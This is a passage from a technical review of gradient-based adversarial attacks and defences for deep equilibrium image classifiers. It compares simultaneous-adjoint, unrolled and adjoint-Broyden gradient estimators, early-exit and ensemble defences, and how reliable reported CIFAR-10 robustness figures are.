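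Let $w_n = (I - J_n)^{-\top}\nabla_z L(z_n)$, the adjoint state that an exact solve at $z_n$ would give. Substituting the definitions into the update leads to

$$u_{n+1} = u_n + \beta\,(I - E_n)(w_n - u_n).$$

If the inverse estimate were perfect, $E_n$ would be zero and each update would move $u_n$ a fraction β of the way to $w_n$. The adjoint state would be a moving average of the exact adjoints at the states visited so far, and the older adjoints would decay more slowly with a smaller β.

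Subtracting u and taking norms gives

$$\lVert u_{n+1} - u\rVert \le (1-\beta\eta)\,\lVert u_n - u\rVert + \beta\,\lVert I - E_n\rVert\,\lVert w_n - u\rVert.$$

The first term on the right shrinks the error by a fixed factor. The second appears because the forward solver has not reached the fixed point yet. Yang and colleagues drop this second term because they assume that $w_n$ converges strictly faster than $u_n$. They conclude that after enough steps each adjoint state is closer to $u$ than the one before.

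Proving convergence does not require dropping the extra term. If the forward solver converges and the derivatives are continuous near the fixed point, $w_n$ tends to u and the extra term tends to zero. The error then also tends to zero, because each step shrinks it by a fixed factor and adds a disturbance that tends to zero. With the extra term kept, though, the error could grow at some steps.

The second assumption is harder to satisfy. At the first step $H_0 = -I$, so $E_0 = J_0^\top$, and the assumption requires the layer to be a contraction around the zero state. Each Broyden step corrects $H$ in only one direction, so after seven corrections $E_n$ still acts like $J_n^\top$ on all but at most seven of the state's roughly 61,440 dimensions (the earlier estimate for this model). Over eight steps, the assumption therefore comes close to requiring a contraction, which a general DEQ doesn't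 guarantee.

This condition is still weaker in one respect than the one in SHINE's convergence proof, because the error only has to stay below 1 rather than approach zero as the solver iterates.

An attacker doesn't need $u_n$ to converge. Yang and colleagues point out that they use it only as an estimate, and a poor estimate can make the attack fail but can't make a successful adversarial image invalid. Convergence isn't desirable for an attack on $z_3$ either, because the limit $u$ is the adjoint at the fixed point. A converged simultaneous adjoint therefore reproduces the ready-made exact gradient.

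They chose the β that gave the strongest attack, which was 0.5 for the unrolling-trained (8/7) models and 0.05 for the exact-trained (50/50) model. With a perfect inverse estimate and a settled state, eight steps at 0.5 would leave about 0.4% of the initial gap, and 50 steps at 0.05 would leave about 8%.

### Unrolling from an intermediate state

The other estimator, which Yang and colleagues call *unrolled intermediates*, is the unrolled phantom gradient with a different starting point. The attacker runs the solver for n steps without recording them and takes $z_n$ as the constant starting state $\hat z_0$. The attacker then applies the damped layer k times to reach $\hat z_k$ and backpropagates the loss at $\hat z_k$ through those k steps to the image.

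If n is the last solver step, this is the ready-made unrolled gradient. The attacker has three settings to choose.

The starting state n decides which part of the solver's path the attacker ignores, since everything before $z_n$ counts as a constant. The number of steps k decides how much feedback the gradient includes. With k = 1 it contains only a pixel's direct effect on the layer's output, and every further step adds effects that pass through the state once more. It also takes more memory and moves the loss to a later state. The damping λ sets how far each step moves. With k = 1 the gradient is

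$$\lambda\,\Big(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\Big|_{z_n}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_z L(\hat z_1),$$

so for PGD, which ignores length, λ matters only because it changes the state at which the loss gradient is taken.

The unrolled steps differ from the solver's steps. In the example f(z; x) = x + z²/4, one undamped step from $z_1 = 0.75$ gives 0.89, while Broyden's next state is 0.92. The attacker differentiates through a short sequence of steps that starts at the solver's state $z_n$ but doesn't follow the solver's path from there.

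Yang and colleagues attacked $z_3$ of the unrolling-trained model from each of the eight states, using k = 1, 5 and 9 unrolling steps and damping factors λ = 0.5 and 1. The strongest attack started at $z_1$ and used a single undamped step. Unrolling for many steps from $z_1$ or $z_2$ weakened the attack, perhaps because the gradient estimates became inaccurate.

Unrolling from $z_3$ was a weak attack on $z_3$. They infer that a perturbation has to go through some of the forward pass before it distorts the state enough. The formula suggests a simpler reason. An attacker who unrolls from $z_3$ holds it constant, so the gradient omits how $z_3$ depends on the image and describes a later state instead. Attacking $z_3$ this way requires starting from an earlier state. This doesn't explain why starting from $z_1$ worked better than starting from $z_2$, since a single step from $z_2$ should land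 closer to $z_3$.

### From a gradient estimate to an attack

To use either estimate in PGD, an attacker substitutes it for the loss gradient in the update and keeps the sign operation, the step size and the projection onto the perturbation budget the same. Each PGD step changes the image, so the attacker has to run the solver and the estimator from the start at every step, ten times in PGD-10.

Yang and colleagues also combine the states by adding up their gradients,

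$$\sum_n \tilde\nabla_n,$$

and do the same with the unrolled estimates. They describe this as an average, and for PGD it makes no difference, since dividing by the number of states doesn't change a sign.

States with long gradients dominate the sum. Take the layer W = (0.5, 0; −4, 0.5) again, with the loss equal to the sum of the two state values, and use plain iteration and β = 1. In a linear layer with this setup, $u_n$ is exactly the gradient of the loss at $z_n$:

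| State | Gradient of the loss | Best possible gain | Gain from the summed gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| $z_1$ | (1, 1) | 2ε | 0 |
| $z_2$ | (−2.5, 1.5) | 4ε | 4ε |
| $z_3$ | (−6.25, 1.75) | 8ε | 8ε |
| Sum | (−7.75, 4.25) | | |

The summed attack lowers the first pixel and raises the second. This is the best attack on $z_2$ and $z_3$, but it leaves the loss at $z_1$ unchanged.

If the defender predicts from the average of all states, summing the loss gradients from each state doesn't quite give the gradient of the defended model's loss. That model computes its loss once, at the averaged state, so its gradient uses the same loss gradient for every state, whereas the summed attack uses a separate one at each state. The two match when the loss is linear, as in the table, and can differ a good deal when the classifier's output changes sharply between early and late states.

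In AutoAttack, the estimates replace the gradients in every attack except SQUARE, which doesn't need them. AutoAttack's two PGD variants also use the loss to decide when to reduce their step size, so the attacker has to supply a loss as well as a gradient. If that loss comes from a different state than the one the model predicts from, the variants adjust their step size using the wrong loss.

### Solving for the state, the adjoint and the image together

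The merged attack that Gurumurthy and colleagues proposed in 2021 also updates an adjoint state during the forward pass, together with the image. They write the method for minimising a loss. Written for an attacker, with Π again the projection onto the budget, one iteration is

$$\begin{aligned} z &\leftarrow (1-\alpha_z)\,z + \alpha_z f(z;x),\\ u &\leftarrow (1-\alpha_u)\,u + \alpha_u\big(J^\top u + \nabla_z L(z)\big),\\ x &\leftarrow \Pi\Big(x + \alpha_x \Big(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\Big)^{\!\top} u\Big), \end{aligned}$$

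with a separate step size for each line. An acceleration method that combines several past iterates runs on top.

This method uses intermediate states but doesn't target them. If the image, z and u all converge, z is a fixed point for the final image and u is its exact adjoint state, the same pair an attacker using the exact gradient would use at a converged final state. The intermediate z also isn't a state that the deployed model would compute for the current image, because the image keeps changing while z is being updated.

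The coupling makes convergence harder because a change to the image changes both z's fixed point and the adjoint system. Gurumurthy and colleagues give a sufficient condition on the joint system (strong monotonicity and a small enough step size), but say that translating it into conditions on the layer and the loss is less straightforward. With small step sizes and suitably designed layers and losses, their method converged reliably, though it often took 50 to 100 iterations, where an ordinary DEQ takes 10 to 20. It was still faster than PGD in their MNIST timing.

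The choice of solver matters more here than in an ordinary forward pass. In a test on image reconstruction, Gurumurthy and colleagues note that Broyden's method looks for any point where the joint residual is zero, so it may move toward arbitrary stationary points. For an attacker, these could include an image at a minimum of the loss. Gurumurthy and colleagues instead used a variant of Anderson acceleration that reached the lowest loss but fluctuated, and they picked the output with a heuristic that balanced a small residual against a small loss.

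Yang and colleagues present the simultaneous adjoint as the more flexible design. The image stays fixed during each solve, so the attacker can stop updating u at any step without disturbing the states. But the simultaneous adjoint needs a full solve for every PGD step, which the joint method avoids.

### The adjoint Broyden method

SHINE, which also reuses Broyden's inverse estimate, would give an attacker the adjoint state $-H_n^\top \nabla_z L(z_n)$ at any solver step with a single multiplication. The simultaneous adjoint produces the same vector if β = 1 and $u_n$ is still zero. It then updates $u_n$ at every step using the layer's true Jacobian. In directions that Broyden's method hasn't explored, SHINE stays at the one-step gradient, while the simultaneous adjoint keeps adding damped Neumann terms, with β in place of λ.

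The steered variant of SHINE changes how the solver corrects its inverse estimate. The ordinary Broyden correction makes H agree with the last change in the state. The *adjoint Broyden* correction takes SHINE's current adjoint estimate, $a_n = -H_n^\top \nabla_z L(z_n)$, and requires

$$a_n^\top H_{n+1}^{-1} = a_n^\top (J_{n+1} - I).$$

The inverse of the new estimate then matches the true matrix J − I exactly along $a_n$. This takes a vector–Jacobian product as well as a function evaluation, so the solver must store the layer's activations. Ramzi and colleagues prove that the resulting gradient converges to the exact gradient if the forward solver converges and the inverse estimates stay bounded.

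Yang and colleagues tried the adjoint Broyden method as an attack and compared it with the simultaneous adjoint on two models trained with unrolling, which had 10 and 48 million parameters. The simultaneous adjoint reduced accuracy more in 11 of 15 distinct comparisons, and the adjoint Broyden method did so in the other four, all on the smaller model. Attacks using unrolled intermediates were stronger than both in most cases.

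### Time and memory

Yang and colleagues report that PGD-10 took 6,479 ms per batch with the last adjoint state of the simultaneous method, about 21% longer than the 5,369 ms it took with the unrolled gradient at the final state. They conclude that the adjoint updates don't take up most of the running time. The two timings support this only loosely, because their 1,110 ms difference compares two estimators and doesn't isolate the time spent on either.

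Their operation count is more informative. Updating $u_n$ takes about as much work as updating $z_n$, and computing $v_n$ takes as much work as one residual evaluation in an ordinary backward solve. The attacker doesn't have to build the second inverse estimate that a separate backward Broyden solve would need.

The comparison may be different for attacks that use all the states. One backward pass through the layer at $z_n$, started from $u_n$, yields both the product needed for the next adjoint update and the input gradient $\tilde\nabla_n$. A single run of the solver therefore gives the gradients for every state with almost no extra computation. With unrolling, the attacker has to run k extra layer applications for each state and backpropagate through them. For eight states and k = 5, that is 40 extra applications per PGD step.

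Yang and colleagues argue that an attack on a DEQ can fairly give up constant memory, the model's main attraction. Constant memory is a convenience for the people who train and run the model, while a white-box attacker has full access by definition and may store every step of the solver. Limiting the attacker's memory would only make the measured robustness depend on the attacker's hardware.

Neither estimator needs much memory in practice. The simultaneous adjoint keeps the current state, the adjoint state, one layer's activations and the corrections that Broyden's method already stores. Unrolling keeps the activations of k layer applications.

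### What the estimators hold fixed

Both methods use less memory than full backpropagation through the solver because they treat part of its computation as constant. In the example f(z; x) = x + z²/4 at x = 0.75, suppose that the deployed model stops after two Broyden steps and that the loss is the state itself. The true gradient is then the slope of $z_2$:

| Estimate | Gradient |
|---|---|
| Exact gradient, evaluated at $z_2$ | 1.86 |
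| Simultaneous adjoint, $u_2$ with β = 1 | 1.46 |
| Simultaneous adjoint, $u_2$ with β = 0.5 | 0.92 |
| Unrolled from $z_1$, k = 1, λ = 1 | 1.00 |
| Unrolled from $z_1$, k = 2, λ = 1 | 1.45 |
| Backpropagation through both Broyden steps | 1.51 |

The simultaneous adjoint with β = 1 has an error of 0.05. In this example, the whole error comes from treating the inverse estimate $H_1$ as a constant. $H_1$ actually changes with the image, because Broyden's method computes it from the residuals. With larger states, a second error arises because the simultaneous adjoint multiplies by the Jacobians in the order the solver visits them, while backpropagation would use the reverse order.

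Unrolling from $z_1$ ignores how $z_1$ depends on the image and replaces the second Broyden step with plain steps. The value of 1.45 for k = 2 is close to the true slope partly by luck, because these two errors have opposite signs.

Every estimate in the table has the right sign, so PGD would take the correct step with any of them. In a real state, which has tens of thousands of values, the omitted terms can change the signs at some pixels. Neither estimator differentiates through every Broyden step, so an attack that uses either one is adapted to the solver but still follows an approximate gradient.

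## How much did measured accuracy fall under these attacks?

Robustness accumulation makes the intermediate states of an adversarially trained DEQ look safer than its final state. In 2022, Yang and colleagues measured this effect by building attacked images with the gradient at the final state, running the solver on those images and passing each solver state to the model's classifier. The table gives their results for the 10-million-parameter models when the attacker used the unrolled gradient.

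| Model | Clean, final state (%) | Clean, best intermediate state (%) | Attacked, final state (%) | Attacked, best intermediate state (%) | Gap under attack (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-trained (8/7) | 78.24 | 73.12 | 37.07 | 53.09 | 16.02 |
| Exact-trained (18/20) | 73.16 | 72.02 | 40.00 | 51.07 | 11.07 |
| Exact-trained (30/30) | 81.17 | 87.72 | 37.12 | 62.74 | 25.62 |
| Exact-trained (50/50) | 73.51 | 86.98 | 36.70 | 73.93 | 37.23 |
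| Unrolling-trained (8/7) | 78.03 | 79.57 | 42.67 | 51.90 | 9.23 |

Among the three exact-trained models with longer solves, the gap widens as the solver gets more steps. In the (50/50) model, the best intermediate state has twice the accuracy of the final state.

In the (30/30) and (50/50) models, the best intermediate state also classifies clean images more accurately than the final state, by about 7 and 13 points. Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, and here it seems to have done so mainly at the final state. This fits the training objective, which includes the loss only at the final state, as Yang and colleagues noted in 2023. Because training does not directly make the earlier states robust, there is reason to doubt that they are.

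The gap between final-state and intermediate-state accuracy depends on the attack and on the training. When the attacker uses the exact gradient on the exact-trained (8/7) model, whose solver never converges, the final state keeps 79.97% accuracy and the best intermediate state keeps 63.95%. The final state looks better because that gradient is nearly useless for attacking it. In a model with normal training, ready-made PGD-10 reduces the accuracy of every state to zero or close to it, leaving little or no gap.

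The gap could mean that intermediate states are more robust, or that the ready-made gradient doesn't work well against them. Yang and colleagues favoured the second explanation, because the ready-made gradient ignores the solver's path. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2020) had found similar gradient masking in *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients*, which tested normally trained networks containing neural ODE layers. Under a 20-step PGD attack, these networks kept up to 71.20% accuracy if the solver adapted its step size and 0% if the step size was fixed. Deciding between the two explanations for DEQs requires attacking the intermediate states directly.

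### Predicting from one early state, or from all of them

The *early-state defence* stops the solver at an intermediate state and predicts from it. To choose the exit step, Yang and colleagues attack a development set with ready-made PGD-10, measure the accuracy of every state and pick the most accurate one. They do this once, before testing, and use the same step for every test image.

The *ensemble defence* classifies the average of all the states the solver produces. Neither defence needs extra memory. The ensemble has to store only a running total, and the 10-million-parameter model used 3.77 GB with the final state, the early state or the ensemble.

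Choosing the exit step this way is risky. The rule ranks the states by their accuracy under an attack that doesn't target them, so it can pick a state just because the attack misses it. In the normally trained model, the rule picked the first state, which classifies only 38.81% of clean images correctly, because every other state had zero accuracy under attack.

Yang and colleagues also give a reason why stopping early might help. The attacked image enters the layer again at every step, so each new state inherits the distortion of the previous one and adds more. Yang and colleagues wrote this as an inequality in 2023, treating the solver as plain iteration. With $\tilde z_n$ for the state under attack and Δx for the change to the image,

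$$\lVert \tilde z_{n+1} - z_{n+1}\rVert \le \lVert f(\tilde z_n; x+\Delta x) - f(\tilde z_n; x)\rVert + \lVert f(\tilde z_n; x) - f(z_n; x)\rVert.$$

The first term on the right is the new distortion from the image, and the second is the distortion already in the state, as transformed by the layer.

But a smaller distortion doesn't necessarily make a state more robust. For f(z; x) = 0.9z + x, a change of δ in x moves the state by 2.71δ after three plain steps and by 5.70δ after eight. The state itself grows from 2.71x to 5.70x, so the distortion is the same fraction of the state at both points. A classifier whose scores are proportional to the state would make the same decision at either step. Whether an early exit helps in a real network depends on how far each state is from the classifier's decision boundary, which the inequality doesn't include.

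A better argument for the ensemble, at least when the loss is linear in the state, is that an attacker can gain no more against the averaged state than the average of the gains available against each state separately. The gain is smaller unless one perturbation is best for all the states. In the earlier two-pixel layer with W = (0.5, 0; −4, 0.5), the best attacks on the first three plain-iteration states gain 2ε, 4ε and 8ε, an average of 4.67ε, while the best attack on their average gains only 4ε. The first state alone would still be safer, since the best attack on it gains only 2ε.

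### Attacking the state that makes the prediction

Yang and colleagues tested the original model, the early-state defence and the ensemble defence on two 10-million-parameter models. They attacked each with PGD-10 using six gradient estimates, three from the simultaneous adjoint and three from unrolling. Each method supplied a gradient at the final state, a gradient at an intermediate state, and the sum of the gradients at all states. For the intermediate gradient, they tried many candidates, kept the one that most reduced the accuracy of the early-state defence, and reported its results in all three cases.

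In the table, "adjoint" stands for the simultaneous adjoint, and the entries are accuracies in per cent from 2022.

| Model and defence | Clean | Adjoint, final | Adjoint, intermediate | Adjoint, summed | Unrolled, final | Unrolled, intermediate | Unrolled, summed | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrolling-trained (8/7), final state | 78.03 | 49.81 | 59.49 | 54.91 | 42.67 | 62.24 | 51.52 | 42.67 |
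| Unrolling-trained (8/7), early state | 79.57 | 54.90 | 39.19 | 42.76 | 51.90 | 29.38 | 34.20 | 29.38 |
| Unrolling-trained (8/7), ensemble | 79.67 | 51.52 | 52.43 | 49.47 | 49.02 | 55.10 | 47.12 | 47.12 |
| Exact-trained (50/50), final state | 73.51 | 37.77 | 70.52 | 43.70 | 36.70 | 69.29 | 48.08 | 36.70 |
| Exact-trained (50/50), early state | 86.98 | 75.25 | 12.44 | 40.12 | 73.93 | 18.24 | 26.22 | 12.44 |
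| Exact-trained (50/50), ensemble | 75.12 | 40.20 | 72.41 | 45.06 | 39.18 | 68.83 | 49.10 | 39.18 |

The early-state defence on the (50/50) model appeared by far the most robust when the attacker used the adjoint state at the end of the solve, with 75.25% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 12.44% when the attacker used an intermediate adjoint state instead. Unrolling from an intermediate state reduced accuracy from 73.93% to 18.24%. On the unrolling-trained model, the unrolled attack reduced the early-state defence's accuracy from 51.90% to 29.38%, and AutoAttack with the same two gradients reduced it from 56.86% to 25.41%.

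In both models, intermediate states looked more robust than the final state under attacks aimed at the final state. Under the strongest attack on each, however, exiting early made both models less robust. Accuracy was 12.44% at the early state and 36.70% at the final state in one model, and 29.38% and 42.67% in the other.

The intermediate attacks were weak against models that predict from the final state. On the (50/50) model, the attack that cut the early-state defence's accuracy to 12.44% cut the final state's accuracy only to 70.52%, 3 points below its clean accuracy. The ready-made attack with the unrolled gradient cut the final state's accuracy to 36.70%.

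PGD needs only a gradient from the model, so each column of the table in effect shows one set of attacked images classified by three defences. Under the intermediate adjoint attack on the (50/50) model, accuracy was 70.52% at the final state and 12.44% at the early state. At least 58% of the images were therefore misclassified at the early state but classified correctly at the final one. The attack on the final state had the opposite effect, with at least 37% of its images classified correctly at the early state but misclassified at the final one.

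The solver's convergence explains the first of these results. An early state depends on the steps that led to it, and an attacker can exploit that dependence without moving the fixed point much. Later steps then bring the state close to a fixed point that still gives the right answer. An attack on the final state has to move the fixed point, and much of that movement comes from feedback that builds up over many steps. After only a few steps, the state may have changed too little to flip the prediction.

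The two-pixel layer is the simplest example of this mismatch. The best attack on its first state lowers the loss at the fixed point, and the best attack on the fixed point does not change the loss at the first state. In the real models, though, mismatched attacks usually still lowered accuracy a little.

An attacker therefore has to know which state the model predicts from and compute the gradient for that state. Low accuracy under an intermediate attack is weak evidence that the original model is vulnerable. Nor does a model that exits early prove robust just because its accuracy stays high under a ready-made attack. Anyone who reports that a DEQ survives an attack should also report which state the attack targets and which state the model predicts from.

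### From six attacks to one score

To get one number for a model, Yang and colleagues take the lowest accuracy for each defence across all the attacks, and then the highest of these minimums across the defences. If A(d, a) is the accuracy of defence d under attack a, the score is

$$\max_d \; \min_a \; A(d, a).$$

The order reflects who knows what. The defender picks a defence first, and the attacker then picks the best attack on it.

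For the unrolling-trained (8/7) model, the minimum accuracy under attack is 42.67% with the final state, 29.38% with the early state and 47.12% with the ensemble. The model's score is the highest of these minimums, 47.12%. For the (50/50) model, the minimums are 36.70%, 12.44% and 39.18%, so the score is 39.18%. The sum of the unrolled gradients reduced the ensemble's accuracy most on the (8/7) model, while the unrolled gradient at the final state reduced it most on the (50/50) model.

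The number of solver steps may explain this difference. An average over eight states gives the early ones substantial weight, so an attacker benefits from targeting all of them. In a 50-step solve, most of the states may already be close to the fixed point, so the average is nearly the final state. The (50/50) ensemble behaves much like the (50/50) final state. Its clean accuracy is 75.12%, compared with 73.51% for the final state, and its accuracy under each of the six attacks is within 3 points of the final state's.

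The ensemble helps most where the states differ. On the (8/7) model, the ensemble's accuracy under the six attacks ranges from 47.12% to 55.10%, while the early-state defence's ranges from 29.38% to 54.90%. An attack that works very well on some states works less well on others, so averaging limits the damage any one of these attacks can do.

One drawback of the scoring rule is that it ignores clean accuracy. For the normally trained model, the early-state defence has a minimum accuracy of 1.31% and the other two defences have minimums of 0.00%, so the model's score is 1.31%. That score comes from the early-state defence, which misclassifies six in ten unaltered images.

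The rule also takes the lowest of several averages. AutoAttack's convention is stricter and counts an image as robust only if every attack fails on it. Scoring this way would give a lower number because the six attacks fool different images, but the table alone does not show how much lower.

The most serious problem is that, unlike the early-state defence, the ensemble has not faced an attack matched to it. Yang and colleagues chose the intermediate attack for the damage it did to the early-state defence, so they did not report the strongest intermediate attack on the ensemble. The summed gradients come closer to a matched attack, but they are not the gradient of the ensemble's own loss, which the model computes once, at the averaged state. An attacker could run the solver once to find that state, then use its loss gradient in the estimate for every solver step. None of the six attacks does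 this, so part of the ensemble's lead may come from the lack of a matched attack.

### The larger model and AutoAttack

Yang and colleagues repeated the tests on an unrolling-trained (8/7) model with 48 million parameters. They ran both PGD-10 and AutoAttack on this model and on the smaller unrolling-trained one, but reported no AutoAttack results for the (50/50) model, so its score of 39.18% comes from PGD-10 alone. The table gives each defence's lowest accuracy, in per cent, across the six gradients.

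| Model | Defence | Clean | Lowest under PGD-10 | Lowest under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million parameters | Final state | 78.03 | 42.67 | 37.27 |
| 10 million parameters | Early state | 79.57 | 29.38 | 25.41 |
| 10 million parameters | Ensemble | 79.67 | 47.12 | 48.37 |
| 48 million parameters | Final state | 82.92 | 48.58 | 43.97 |
| 48 million parameters | Early state | 80.12 | 48.88 | 56.58 |
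| 48 million parameters | Ensemble | 81.17 | 51.70 | 54.09 |

The strongest PGD attack reduced the early-state defence's accuracy much less on the larger model than on the smaller one. The larger model's fourth state was the most robust, keeping 52.08% accuracy under ready-made PGD-10 with the unrolled gradient, only 3.5 points more than the final state. Unrolling from an intermediate state was a weaker attack than the ready-made one, leaving accuracy at 55.70%. The strongest PGD attack, which used the summed unrolled gradients, reduced the fourth state's accuracy to 48.88%, about 3 points below the ready-made result. The same comparison on the smaller model showed a drop of more than 22 points.

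The simultaneous adjoint also showed no sign of hidden weakness in the larger model's early state. For each of the three defences, its "final" and "intermediate" results are identical, presumably because the last adjoint state was the strongest candidate. Either the larger model's early states are about as robust as its final state, or the gradient estimates are less accurate for a larger model. The experiments do not separate these explanations, and Yang and colleagues show tests of individual attack settings only for the smaller models.

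When each defence is judged by the lower of its accuracies under PGD-10 and AutoAttack, the ensemble does best on both models, at 47.12% and 51.70%. Yang and colleagues mark the ensemble as the best defence under both attacks. That is correct for PGD-10, but under AutoAttack the early-state defence does best on the larger model, at 56.58% against the ensemble's 54.09%.

AutoAttack is normally stronger than PGD-10 on ordinary networks, but here accuracy was lower under PGD-10 in 30 of 36 comparisons. The largest reversal was for the smaller model's early state under the intermediate gradient from the simultaneous adjoint, where accuracy was 39.19% under PGD-10 and 55.47% under AutoAttack. Yang and colleagues suggest that AutoAttack overfits to the gradient it receives, so its images do less harm to a defence that predicts from another state. They also note that the gradients are approximations.

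Another result suggests that mismatch is a large part of the explanation. AutoAttack includes SQUARE, which alone reduced accuracy at the smaller model's final state to 45.34%, so AutoAttack should never leave accuracy there much higher. But five of its six results for that state are higher, and one is 65.53%. Random variation or fewer queries could explain an excess of a few points, but hardly 20. AutoAttack probably built its images against whichever state supplied the gradient, and the model then classified them at the final state. If so, many of the AutoAttack figures come from images made for one state and tested on another, and the high ones are weak evidence of robustness.

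The AutoAttack result of 25.41% for the smaller model's early state doesn't have this problem, because each successful attack proves that the image is vulnerable. Only the high figures are in doubt, including the 56.58% for the larger model's early state.

### Which gradients worked best

In Yang and colleagues' tests on the smaller unrolling-trained model, attacks using the adjoint state $u_{n+1}$ did the most damage to $z_n$. The strongest attack on the early-state defence, which predicts from $z_3$, therefore used $u_4$. Attacks on the final state grew stronger with each successive adjoint state.

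This is good evidence that the solver's intermediate states contain information an attacker can use, because an attack that ignored timing would have had the same best adjoint state for every target. However, the pattern depends on the solver converging, and it disappeared in the exact-trained model with a broken solver.

The best unrolling setting against $z_3$ was a single undamped step from $z_1$. This may be specific to one model, since the 2023 follow-up by Yang and colleagues found that damping of 0.5 always gave stronger attacks than no damping. An evaluator should therefore search over the starting state, the number of steps and the damping for each new model instead of copying the best setting from an earlier one.

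Making the ready-made gradient more accurate mattered much less than choosing the right target. When Yang and colleagues raised the backward solver's limit from 7 to 20 steps, accuracy under the exact-gradient attack fell by only about 1 more point at both the early and final states. The early state still had more than 50% accuracy, while an unrolled gradient aimed at it reduced accuracy to 29.38%. More computation on the gradient at the final state would not have revealed the early state's weakness.

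The adjoint Broyden method of Ramzi and colleagues did not change any of the scores. The table compares it with the other two methods under PGD-10 against the smaller unrolling-trained model.

| Defence | Gradient | Simultaneous adjoint (%) | Adjoint Broyden (%) | Unrolled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final state | Final | 49.81 | 52.34 | 42.67 |
| Final state | Intermediate | 59.49 | 58.22 | 62.24 |
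| Final state | Summed | 54.91 | 58.06 | 51.52 |
| Early state | Final | 54.90 | 45.29 | 51.90 |
| Early state | Intermediate | 39.19 | 43.48 | 29.38 |
| Early state | Summed | 42.76 | 45.47 | 34.20 |
| Ensemble | Final | 51.52 | 49.24 | 49.02 |
| Ensemble | Intermediate | 52.43 | 49.24 | 55.10 |
| Ensemble | Summed | 49.47 | 53.04 | 47.12 |

Adjoint Broyden was the strongest of the three methods in three of these nine comparisons. In the informative one, its gradient at the final state reduced the early-state defence's accuracy to 45.29%, about 10 points lower than the simultaneous adjoint did. Updating its inverse estimate along the attacker's adjoint direction may make its final gradient less specific to the final state. Unrolling from an intermediate state still reduced the early-state defence's accuracy much further.

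On the larger model, adjoint Broyden was the weakest of the three methods in eight of the nine comparisons and left at least 59.26% accuracy in all nine. Unrolling was usually the strongest method on both models, but on the exact-trained (50/50) model it left the early-state defence with 18.24% accuracy, while the simultaneous adjoint left it with 12.44%. Using only unrolling would have overstated the defence's accuracy by about 6 points on the (50/50) model, and using only the simultaneous adjoint would have overstated it by about 10 points on the (8/7) model.

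## How close are the reported figures to the worst case?

The best 2022 scores were 47.12% for the 10-million-parameter model and 51.70% for the 48-million-parameter model. Both are upper bounds on worst-case accuracy. The size of the overestimate matters most for Yang and colleagues' 2022 claim that adversarially trained DEQs are about as robust as ordinary networks of the same size.

### Do equilibrium models match ordinary networks?

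They compared their models with ResNet-18 and WRN-34-10, a wider network with about 48 million parameters. The figures for these two networks came from a 2021 study of adversarial training by Pang and others. For the DEQs they used the ensemble defence, which predicts from the average of all solver states. The table also gives results for the same DEQs when they predict from the final state, as a DEQ normally does. All entries are percentage accuracies on CIFAR-10.

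| Model | Parameters | Clean | PGD-10 | AutoAttack | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 10 million | 82.52 | 53.58 | 48.51 | 48.51 |
| DEQ, ensemble | 10 million | 79.67 | 47.12 | 48.37 | 47.12 |
| DEQ, final state | 10 million | 78.03 | 42.67 | 37.27 | 37.27 |
| WRN-34-10 | 48 million | 86.07 | 56.60 | 52.19 | 52.19 |
| DEQ, ensemble | 48 million | 81.17 | 51.70 | 54.09 | 51.70 |
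| DEQ, final state | 48 million | 82.92 | 48.58 | 43.97 | 43.97 |

Yang and colleagues concluded that DEQs are competitive with ordinary networks or even slightly more robust. The claim that they are more robust rests on one comparison, 54.09% for the larger DEQ under AutoAttack against 52.19% for WRN-34-10. But plain PGD-10 reduced the same DEQ's accuracy to 51.70%, so its robust accuracy can be no higher than that. This is 0.49 points below WRN-34-10, about the sampling error on 10,000 test images, so these numbers alone don't show that either model is more robust. The DEQ's accuracy on clean images is also 4.90 points lower.

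Even the tie overstates the DEQ's relative robustness, because its 51.70% comes from one attack with ten steps, while the 52.19% it is compared with comes from AutoAttack's four combined attacks. Under PGD-10 alone, the larger DEQ is 4.90 points behind WRN-34-10 and the smaller one is 6.46 points behind ResNet-18. Without the ensemble defence, the smaller DEQ's accuracy under AutoAttack is 37.27%, 11.24 points below ResNet-18, and the larger one is 8.22 points below WRN-34-10.

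A year later the same group gave a less favourable account. Yang and colleagues wrote in their 2023 paper that general DEQs were still less robust than ordinary networks, and in the slides for the same work they called the robustness of DEQs inferior.

The DEQs' training recipe may have put them at a disadvantage. Researchers have spent years tuning adversarial training for ordinary networks, usually with stochastic gradient descent, weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero) and early stopping. The DEQs were trained with the Adam optimizer and no weight decay. When Yang and colleagues tried a weight decay of 0.0005 on a DEQ in 2023, the loss became undefined after about 20 epochs. A better recipe might produce more robust DEQs, but it would not change how robust the existing ones are.

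### Why a weak AutoAttack is a warning

AutoAttack lowers accuracy by 5.07 points more than PGD-10 on ResNet-18 and by 4.41 points more on WRN-34-10. If a model classifies more images correctly under AutoAttack than under PGD-10, the extra images are not robust, because PGD-10 found adversarial versions of them. For the larger DEQ with the ensemble defence, at least 239 of the 10,000 test images count as robust under AutoAttack even though PGD-10 fooled the model on them. For the smaller DEQ, at least 125 do.

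Yang and colleagues' 2022 explanation, that AutoAttack overfits to the gradient it receives, is plausible. In 2023 they blamed inaccurate gradients from unrolling. If the gradient belongs to a slightly different function from the deployed model, a more thorough search finds a stronger attack on that function, but not necessarily on the deployed model.

The 2022 results fit this explanation fairly well. When the attacker used the unrolled gradient at the final state and the model predicted from that state, AutoAttack lowered accuracy by 5.40 points more than PGD-10 on the smaller model and 4.61 points more on the larger one, almost exactly its advantage on ordinary networks. When the attacker used the simultaneous adjoint against the same final states, the target was right but the gradient was less accurate, and AutoAttack was 1.67 and 2.41 points weaker than PGD-10. No attack on the ensemble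 used the gradient of the defended loss, and AutoAttack was weaker in all twelve comparisons.

If a well-matched AutoAttack lowered the ensemble's accuracy under PGD-10 by the usual five points, the two DEQs would have about 42% and 47% accuracy, clearly less than the ordinary networks. This is an extrapolation from four models, and Yang and colleagues did not run such an attack.

AutoAttack can also fail on models with no solver. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes a frozen classifier behind a trainable, fully differentiable front end. Training the front end preserved clean accuracy and made the model unusually resistant to gradient attacks, and the evidence suggested gradient masking (also called gradient obfuscation). The paper discusses the consequences for automatic packages such as AutoAttack. DEQs call for more caution, because the attacker's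 gradient is usually not the gradient of the deployed model.

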